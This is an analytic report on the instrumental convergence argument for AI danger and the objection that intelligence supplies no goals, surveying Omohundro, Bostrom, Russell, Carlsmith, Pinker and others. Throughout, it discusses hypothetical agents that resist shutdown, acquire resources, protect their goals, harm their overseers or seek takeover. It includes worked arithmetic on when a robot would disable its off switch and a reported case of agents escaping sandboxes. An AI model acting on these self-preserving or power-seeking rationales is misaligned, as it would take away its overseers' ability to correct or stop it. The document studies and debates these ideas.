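# Instrumental convergence as an argument for AI danger, and the objection that intelligence has no direction of its own

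## What the argument and the objection say

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very capable artificial agents with widely different goals would pursue some of the same things as means to those goals, including resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of this idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its name and usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Many warnings that AI could take control away from humanity are based on it.

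According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable agent will seek resources and try to keep running whatever its goal is, because more resources will usually help it achieve that goal and it cannot pursue the goal once someone has switched it off.

The objection, called the directionless view in this report, is that intelligence is a capability that supplies no goals or drives, so more of it does not by itself make a system seek power. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to horns and claws, which help an animal fight but do not give it the urge to dominate.

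The argument and the objection are compatible, because the argument is about agents that are already trying to do something and the objection is about intelligence alone. A person could accept both and still not know what to expect from the systems AI companies are building.

### Intelligence, goals and agents

Both sides mostly mean the same thing by intelligence. For Bostrom it is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and for Pinker it is the ability to find new means to a goal. On this usage a good burglar can be as intelligent as a good detective. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled more than 70 definitions down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave a formula, which Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI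 Research*, write as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, μ is one of a large set of environments, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and w is that environment's weight in the total. Because the reward in each environment is fixed in advance, a high score shows that an agent is good at reaching targets, but not what it would do without a target.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any choice of weights for such a total is arbitrary, so intelligence is not a single quantity by which people and machines could be ranked. This is a problem for forecasts that plot intelligence as a rising line. It matters less here because the argument and the objection both rely only on the weaker claim that some systems are much better than others at finding means to ends across a broad range of tasks.

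An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For a man who flies to Lisbon to see his sister, the visit is the final goal, or close to it, and the plane ticket is an instrumental one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses plane tickets to address a common misreading. Everyone on the plane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean passengers have a drive to buy tickets. If the sister moved in next door, the man would stop buying them. Similarly, predicting that an AI system would act to stay switched on does not require assuming that it fears death.

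An agent is a system that chooses actions based on their expected effects on the world. Someone who packs an umbrella after reading the forecast is acting as an agent. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about a particular outcome. A driver who finds the road closed and takes another route is quite goal-directed, while a clockwork car pushing against a wall is not goal-directed at all.

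A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, such as "refuel when the gauge drops below a quarter, otherwise drive on". A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, as a marking scheme does to exam answers. Engineers use reward functions to train AI systems, while theorists also use them to describe what an agent is trying to achieve, and the two uses are easily confused. The reward function used in training doesn't show what the trained system is trying to achieve, just as a marking scheme doesn't show whether a pupil works for the marks or out of love for the subject.

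These terms make the convergence claim fairly exact. A goal can be represented by a function U that gives each outcome a value, and the best policy for that goal is the one with the highest expected value of U. Arbital calls a broad class of policies, such as all those that involve gathering resources, convergent if it contains the best policy for the great majority of goals that can be written down compactly. It suggests 90% as an admittedly arbitrary threshold. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. The definition allows exceptions, such as a goal of making paperclips without electricity, which would rule out strategies that suit most other paperclip makers.

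### What the orthogonality thesis settles

Both sides of this dispute can accept that an intelligent system could have a strange goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom's main reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

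This thesis is about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* applies it only to the space of possible designs, which includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and draws no conclusion about which of them people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who move from this modest claim to a far stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between a system's intelligence and its motivations. The stronger claim would need evidence about how developers train real systems, which Bostrom's thought experiments cannot provide.

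People who hold the directionless view can easily accept the modest claim. Pinker nearly restates it when he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence." The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Bostrom's own word in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a 2026 essay against instrumental convergence, where he calls intelligence orthogonal to goals and preferences. Bostrom worries that if intelligence and goals are separate, designers cannot count on a brilliant machine to be decent. Pinker is reassured because the same separation gives them no reason to expect it to be domineering. Both inferences seem right, though limited.

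Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental intelligence", which finds ways to reach a given goal, but doubt it for the general intelligence that people have. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. A person raised to count sand grains could come to see the project as pointless, and Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligent machine from doing the same. Bostrom answers that a system might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty this reflection requires. Müller and Cannon's argument also gives little support to the view that intelligence has no direction, because if greater intelligence tended to improve a system's goals, intelligence would have a direction, toward better goals.

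The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a system needs a final goal, since every point on Bostrom's graph is an agent with some goal. Boudry asks the reader to imagine an intelligence that is not on the graph, one that "simply sits there, understanding without striving". The danger argument does not apply to such a system. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* uses an imaginary superintelligence called Sia to describe how Bostrom combines the two theses. Orthogonality implies that Sia's desires are unlikely to resemble ours, and convergence implies that Sia is likely to be a threat whatever those desires are, since even a wish to calculate pi gives a reason to acquire resources without limit. A system with no desires would have no such reason.

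The argument also requires a certain kind of goal. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) objects that people use the word "goal" for both the standing drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation, and the narrow targets of computer programs, which end when the task is done. The disagreement is therefore about whether highly capable systems will have goals in any sense that matters, and whether those goals will be broad and lasting enough to make resources and survival worth pursuing.

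### How developers make an AI agent

The answer may differ from one stage of training to the next. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* explains that a large language model, the kind of model behind current chatbots and agents, consists of billions to trillions of numbers, and that simple arithmetic on those numbers turns an input into an output. Training a model means adjusting these numbers, rather than writing a program line by line.

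The developer first trains the model to predict text. This begins with collecting an enormous body of text and cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each passage, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a villain's speech. At this stage its score depends only on how well it predicts the text, not on what its output might cause in the world.

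Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempt. The score now depends on whether the attempt worked. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers so that whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which is speculative, describes this loop for a hypothetical future model called Agent-3 and lists several things that such a model might come to pursue. It might pursue high scores themselves, or something that merely went along with high scores during training, such as knowledge, power or resources, which are useful for so many tasks.

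Finally, the developer connects the model to tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it (such as running code or searching the web), adds the results to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. Connecting the tools changes what the model's outputs can affect, but not the numbers inside the model. In practice the stages overlap, and developers do much of their reinforcement learning with tools already connected.

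People who disagree about whether AI has goals sometimes have different stages in mind, such as a model on its own and an agent built from it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that there is no reason to think a superintelligent AI would do anything but "sit there waiting for some input from us". This is true of a model on its own, which computes nothing between inputs. But an agent running in a loop gets its next input from the surrounding program, and may work for hours on a single human instruction. Kaplan can fairly reply that the instruction still came from a person, but we can't infer from that what else the system will pursue while carrying it out.

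### Three questions about power

In most of this literature, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money, computing capacity and the freedom to act without interference are all forms of power in this sense. Bostrom's convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things because they would help with a wide range of final goals. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), divides this thesis into claims that need separate support.

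Whether power is useful for most goals is a question about goals and the world, and one can study it without knowing anything about a particular AI system. It is slightly less trivial than it looks, because gathering power has to be better than the alternatives, not merely better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket that would get a traveller to San Francisco, but that nobody should expect the traveller to buy while someone else sells one for $400. Someone who thinks intelligence has no direction of its own can agree that power is useful for most goals without giving up that view.

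The objection that intelligence has no direction of its own is strongest on the question of whether AI systems will pursue what is useful to them. An agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad would find money helpful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* makes a related point from within AI safety research. It argues that anyone who predicts bad outcomes has to take a stance on how AI systems will tend to select their plans, because showing that dangerous plans would work is not enough.

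Agents can seek power without seeking enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people seek some power, if only a monthly salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for existential danger needs the extreme version of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He illustrates this with an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He expects agents with the intended goals to be much harder to build than agents that only look good enough to deploy. In his argument, some agents of the second kind will seek power over people, and this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, which will be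 an existential catastrophe. Convergence supports the steps about difficulty and power-seeking, but a mild tendency to gather resources would not be enough to establish the conclusion.

The bank example works because Thorstad has other final goals that hold him back. Bostrom's sand-counter has none, and for an agent like that, seeking some power may differ little from seeking as much as it can get. How far the example applies to AI therefore depends on whether training gives a system anything that restrains it as Thorstad's scruples restrain him, and on whether that restraint holds when the system could gain a lot by ignoring it.

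## The case that capable agents seek resources and resist shutdown

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good opponents.

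The argument begins with self-improvement, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk. If a chess-playing robot finds a more efficient way to search through moves, it needs to find it only once to play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own program. But a careless change could also alter its goal, as if a lover of books had become a burner of books, and all its skill would then serve the new goal. So the robot also has reason to study its own design closely, record its goal clearly and protect that record from tampering.

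Omohundro also expects such systems to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, spending time and money without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is exploiting, whereas a system that can inspect its own design could look for all of them. This move toward consistency seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Bostrom points out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs. But the rest of the argument doesn't need perfect consistency, as long as the robot keeps choosing actions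 because they lead to more wins.

The robot can't win more games once someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that if the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill that person. It values only winning games, so nothing in its values counts against murder. The robot also needs computing power, and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

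Omohundro does not think this behaviour is inevitable. He recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and making them subject to laws, as societies do with people. He is much more doubtful about simple barriers, because a robot that is locked out of its own code, or given an aversion to changing it, still has a reason to get around the restriction, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. On this view, the system has to value the restraint itself, or it will treat the restraint as an obstacle.

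### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom accepted the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower sometimes overcomes. In his version, intelligence matters because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

The five instrumental goals he names are self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Self-preservation helps an agent that can do more for its goal if it still exists later. But the goal only requires that something survive to keep working on it, and for software that can copy itself, this need not be any particular copy.

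Bostrom regards goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, as in a sense more fundamental than survival. If someone gives a pi-calculating agent a different goal, the agent will calculate fewer digits, so the change is a loss by its present goal. But an agent might sometimes have reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. People sometimes knowingly change their goals too, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one and expects to value the child for its own sake.

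Cognitive enhancement leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for it. Bostrom illustrates the limits of its usefulness with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent wants, such as algorithms that run faster on the same hardware. Its value also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms were against their interests.

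Of the five, resource acquisition does the most to bring an agent into conflict with people. Bostrom gives two reasons why a machine might seek more than a modest amount, even without the desires for comfort and status that partly drive humans to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, almost any matter and energy could serve almost any goal, for instance as computers, backups or defences. Further resources would also take very little effort to obtain, because a single spacecraft able to copy itself could start colonizing a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about one planet could use the extra resources to protect it.

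A limited goal might not stop an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether there really are 32 and whether each meets the specification. Each round of tests would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and could get the resources without giving anything up. Those conditions are demanding, and an agent that lacks the technology to get resources easily, or has rivals of similar power, may find that more resources are not worth the effort. Bostrom says that nobody yet fully understands how competition among superintelligent agents would affect the argument. His strongest conclusion is about an agent with no serious opposition. If its goal were to calculate digits of pi, it might cooperate with people until it expected to calculate more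 digits without them, and then turn against them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the case with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, he writes that the robot will have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. A slide from a workshop talk by Russell (2017) reads, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The incentive arises without anyone building a wish to survive into the robot, because it can't bring coffee while it is off.

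Suppose that the robot will succeed with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. If someone stops it, the probability falls to 0.05, because another person might still bring the coffee. Let V be the value of success to the robot, and let c be whatever it must give up to avoid the shutdown, measured on the same scale. Resisting is worth 0.9V − c and accepting the shutdown is worth 0.05V, so the robot resists whenever

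0.9V − c > 0.05V, which means c < 0.85V

A robot that values only success will therefore resist shutdown whenever the loss from resisting is less than 0.85V, where V is the value of the goal. The calculation doesn't assume that the robot fears death, feels malice or is conscious, but it does assume that resistance is certain to work. If resistance would work only one time in ten, the robot would resist only when the loss was less than 0.085V.

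Russell made the same point in a public exchange in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Zador objected that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and LeCun that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. Both points fit the arithmetic, because retaliation raises c or lowers the chance that resistance works, and after delivery the robot has little or nothing to gain by staying on. But a more capable robot would be at less risk from retaliation. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

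The conclusion can reverse if the robot values something besides coffee. Suppose that obeying an order to stop is worth W to it. Obeying is then worth 0.05V + W, and the robot obeys whenever

W + c > 0.85V

If V is 100 and resisting carries no penalty beyond the loss of W, the robot stops when told to only if W is more than 85. It would stop at W = 90, but at W = 20 it would resist unless the penalty were more than 65. A weight that is enough for one task may be too small for another. If V were 1,000, W would have to be more than 850, so a robot with W = 90 would refuse to stop. An absolute rule against disobedience would avoid this problem, because it makes W larger than any V. But if the rule covered only orders the robot had received, the robot could get around it by breaking its own radio.

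LeCun accepted that a robot whose only objective was to get coffee might behave badly. But he thought anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would include safeguards, just as car makers include brakes. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing Facebook, which had maximized clicks and later stopped. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who guided the discussion, concluded that the dispute was about whether people can handle the mismatch between human values and a machine's objective. He was not certain that they can, but thought it reasonable to expect that they will be able to in the future.

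Russell's remedy is to build the robot to do what people want while leaving it unsure what that is. Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person it serves and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the person knows which is true and presses the off switch only when the plan is harmful, leaving the switch working is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. It loses that reason if the person would mistakenly stop more than three quarters of the good plans, or once the robot becomes certain that its plan is good. In slides from a later talk, Russell sums up the usual approach of giving a machine a fixed objective as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He argues that with the uncertain robot, better AI would lead to better outcomes.

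### Carlsmith's six premises

Convergence alone does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each premise of the longer argument that Thorstad examines. The argument covers the period up to 2070 and concerns AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These agents also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

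| Premise | Probability | Does it lean on convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | No |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | Yes |
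| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Partly: agents with long-term goals have reason to keep gaining power |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he warns that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A reader who now considers the first premise certain, rather than 65% likely, would get a total of about 8%. Doubts about convergence have a larger effect, since halving the figures for premises 3 and 4 would cut the original 5% to about 1.3%.

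Carlsmith's version of convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. He claims that capable planners that already misbehave because of problems with their objectives will, by default, also seek power in unintended ways in some situations. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns might plan, because of flawed objectives, to send electricity to only one of them, yet never consider a plan that involved gaining power, such as hacking into more computers. Training could produce systems like this, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they see. But the grid system would know enough to recognize that power would help, and would have to ignore this every time it made a plan, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". He also says that this part of his argument is one of the places where its abstractions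 are most likely to mislead.

Most people don't spend their lives pursuing power, which makes humans look like a counterexample. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with how hard power is to get. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. In the coffee example's terms, c is high for most people most of the time, but it might be low for a system much more capable than everyone around it. He accepts that ethics also holds people back, which is the role W played for the robot.

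The fifth premise is that damage on the scale of a major disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable, but he sees a reason to expect such failures to be harder to contain than ordinary accidents. A power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

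### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell each start with an agent that already has a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also tries to explain why AI development would produce such agents. The main claim, given in the book's *Resources for Chapter 3*, is that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it reliably steers the world toward a certain sort of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings about the outcome.

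Their argument draws on evolution. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the book's online companion, compares a thermostat with a wasp, which can handle a wider range of problems. Animals that learn from experience can handle still more, and they behave as though they want things. Evolution kept producing such animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar result from selecting AI systems for their ability to solve varied problems.

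*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering toward an outcome. Predictions are all checked against the same reality, so two good forecasters looking out of the same window will come to agree on whether they will next see a blue sky or a grey one. Steering has no such shared standard, and two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war try to bring about different outcomes. More data and computing power may therefore correct an AI's mistaken prediction without anyone working on that mistake in particular, but they won't correct a mistaken goal in the same way. Developers also have no simple score for how far an AI is trying to do what people want.

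This is close to the directionless view. Pinker finds the separation of intelligence and goals reassuring, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a brilliant machine will aim at something, and that its intelligence will do nothing to make that aim good for people. The fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*), covers why an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting the wrong things. Instrumental convergence then explains why odd preferences would be dangerous.

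In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer science blogger who had read the book accepts that a crafty AI intent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The book defines wanting by behaviour, so it is not enough to reply that computers have no desires. A stronger reply would be evidence that AI systems can do very difficult work without steering persistently toward outcomes of their own, or that developers can reliably choose those outcomes.

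## The case that intelligence brings no goals of its own

There are several arguments for the view that intelligence has no goals of its own. Pinker's main argument is about what intelligence is, and Boudry's is about where human drives come from. Other arguments rely on how people build and use AI systems. Each needs a separate answer, because refuting one may not refute the others.

### Intelligence finds means, and ends come from elsewhere

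The fullest statement of the argument from the nature of intelligence is in Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, which builds on the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Pinker separates computation, which turns what a system knows into conclusions, from control, which compares the present state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. He thinks people who expect a superintelligent robot to enslave its makers confuse the two and mistake skill at reasoning for a motive.

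Pinker is right that good reasoning alone doesn't tell us what a system will do. Anyone who says that a machine will want power once it is smart enough is making the mistake he describes. But Omohundro and Bostrom start with a machine that already has a goal, and Pinker's account of control helps show why that matters. Suppose the goal state is a cup of coffee on the desk. A simple controller responds only to the current gap between the desk and the goal, so it does nothing about a shutdown that hasn't happened yet. A controller that can predict would foresee that a shutdown will leave the desk without coffee, and could act in advance. Although intelligence doesn't supply the goal, it gives the second controller a reason to interfere with the off switch.

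Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, made a similar point in September 2026. He said that AI systems at present mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

In *The content intelligence*, Holl (2024) argues that AI systems without human-defined goals would pose no inherent threat to humanity. This seems right, but Holl also says that a system built to pursue a goal assigned by people is at most an intelligent tool, and that it could cause the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky describes only if it were free of any assigned task. The coffee robot is a counterexample, because its only goal is the one its owner gave it, and it resists being switched off only because of that goal.

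Pinker discusses machines that follow an assigned goal too literally, such as an AI that floods a town because its job was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they assume designers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

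The second of these objections fails because it conflicts with Pinker's own claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If he is right about that, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. The AI at the dam may understand that nobody wanted the town flooded and flood it anyway. Pinker adds that choosing well among conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a system can weigh only the goals it has. His objection about the designers is stronger. It depends on how carefully people will test powerful systems, which is a question about engineering and institutions.

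LeCun's recent public statements are mostly about engineering too. He told Fortune that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Asked about the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. In an interview with Cerf (2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), Michael Jordan, another prominent machine learning researcher, also blamed bad engineering. They may be right about the sandboxes, but Omohundro's chess robot also does what its makers asked when it breaks into computers to win more games, so the fact that an AI did what it was asked is no evidence against instrumental convergence.

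In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people. Both are reasons to doubt that a takeover is near, but they don't support the view that intelligence has no direction of its own, since if AI is safe because it isn't smart enough, a smarter AI might not be safe.

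Yann LeCun also argues from human motives. He holds that the smartest people often have no wish to rule, according to the headline of a November video from the Chinese channel Web3天空之城 (2026), *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*. Pinker has made a similar point with a joke, quoted by Boudry in Human Progress, that one advanced form of intelligence did evolve without the urge to conquer, and it is called women. These are good reasons to reject the claim that intelligence always brings ambition. But Boudry concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others interfere with their life goals. These traits correspond to two of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, self-preservation and goal-content integrity, and neither requires a wish to rule.

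### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which a paperclip maker uses human bodies as raw material.

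The first of four arguments in his letter is about intelligence. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his case doesn't depend on anything so grand. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that if GPT-9 is more intelligent still, AI will at some point surpass people. He cites research that found a general factor behind rats' mental abilities, and similar findings across primate species. He says the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets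 and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He also criticizes Pinker for guessing in 2022, when AI models still failed at sums like adding one trophy to two, that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures. GPT-4 then did.

Alexander's position is stronger, because AI systems have kept improving across a broad range of tasks at once. But this argument is about how capable AI will become, and someone could agree with him entirely and still believe that a system better than people at everything would have no goals of its own.

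Alexander and Pinker also disagree about goals. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) describes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. The scorecard credits Pinker with the claim that AI's reliance on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander thinks people will hand over the power. In his 2019 essay, Pinker put the point more strongly, writing that an AI with a will to power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

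Dependence on people would make a takeover harder, but it would not remove the reason to attempt one. For the coffee robot, it means that resistance is less likely to work and that the robot would lose more by resisting. It also gives a power-seeking system a reason to keep people cooperating for as long as it needs them, as Bostrom expects his pi-calculating agent to do.

Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026) opens with an ending from AI 2027 in which a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker finds such forecasts hard to believe, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In the passage he quotes, the AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment". It wants to build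 where people are living, and has no apparent wish to dominate anyone. The observation that machines lack a human appetite for dominance therefore doesn't count against the scenario, though the scenario may be implausible for other reasons.

### Drives that come from natural selection

Pinker also argues that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because they mistake human goals for a feature of intelligence itself. Humans, the one highly intelligent species we know, evolved by natural selection, which is inherently competitive, so their reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources.

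Boudry gives a more detailed version in Human Progress. Evolution gives animals immediate goals, such as food and safety, rather than an explicit aim of spreading their genes. Pursuing these goals tended to spread genes in their ancestors' environments. Staying alive is central among them because reproduction usually depends on it. Boudry sees no reason to expect the same in AI systems unless people breed them under blind selection, where they compete to survive and reproduce without anyone choosing the winners.

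But the coffee robot's reason to avoid shutdown came from its task, not from an instinct, so a newly designed robot could have the same reason. Natural selection is only one way for a system to come to protect itself, and showing that AI systems haven't gone through it doesn't rule out the others.

One of Boudry's own examples suggests that natural selection and planning lead to self-preservation in similar ways. He lists the honeybee's suicidal sting among the exceptions to self-preservation. This behavior can evolve because a worker bee's death can protect relatives that carry its genes. In evolution, then, survival is valuable as a means to reproduction, and it is so useful that creatures with completely different ways of life have evolved a survival instinct. This resembles instrumental convergence, with selection in place of the planning in Bostrom's argument.

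So the evolutionary argument gives good reason to doubt that AI systems will enjoy dominance for its own sake, or hold on to existence when they have nothing left to do. A system with only instrumental reasons to survive would let people switch it off as soon as that helped with its task, which very few animals would do. But the argument does not show that AI systems will be indifferent to being switched off.

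### Domestication and evolvable AI

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich developed the evolutionary argument in the journal Philosophical Studies, in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks believes that the race among AI developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think AI development looks much more like the domestication of animals. People decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they pick cooperative, friendly and obedient ones. Boudry says that with chatbots like ChatGPT, they even favour obsequious ones.

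The dispute reached the journal PNAS in 2026. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry had published a warning there about "evolvable AI". They see it as a separate class of risk because digital systems can now replicate, pass on traits, vary and undergo selection. They distinguish "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Boudry replied in a commentary that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution, though he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat.

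In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Boudry objects that the principle neglects the harm of going without a technology. His example is nuclear power, where excessive caution led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that the principle has more force when a harm would be catastrophic, so the disagreement depends on how likely dangerous evolution is.

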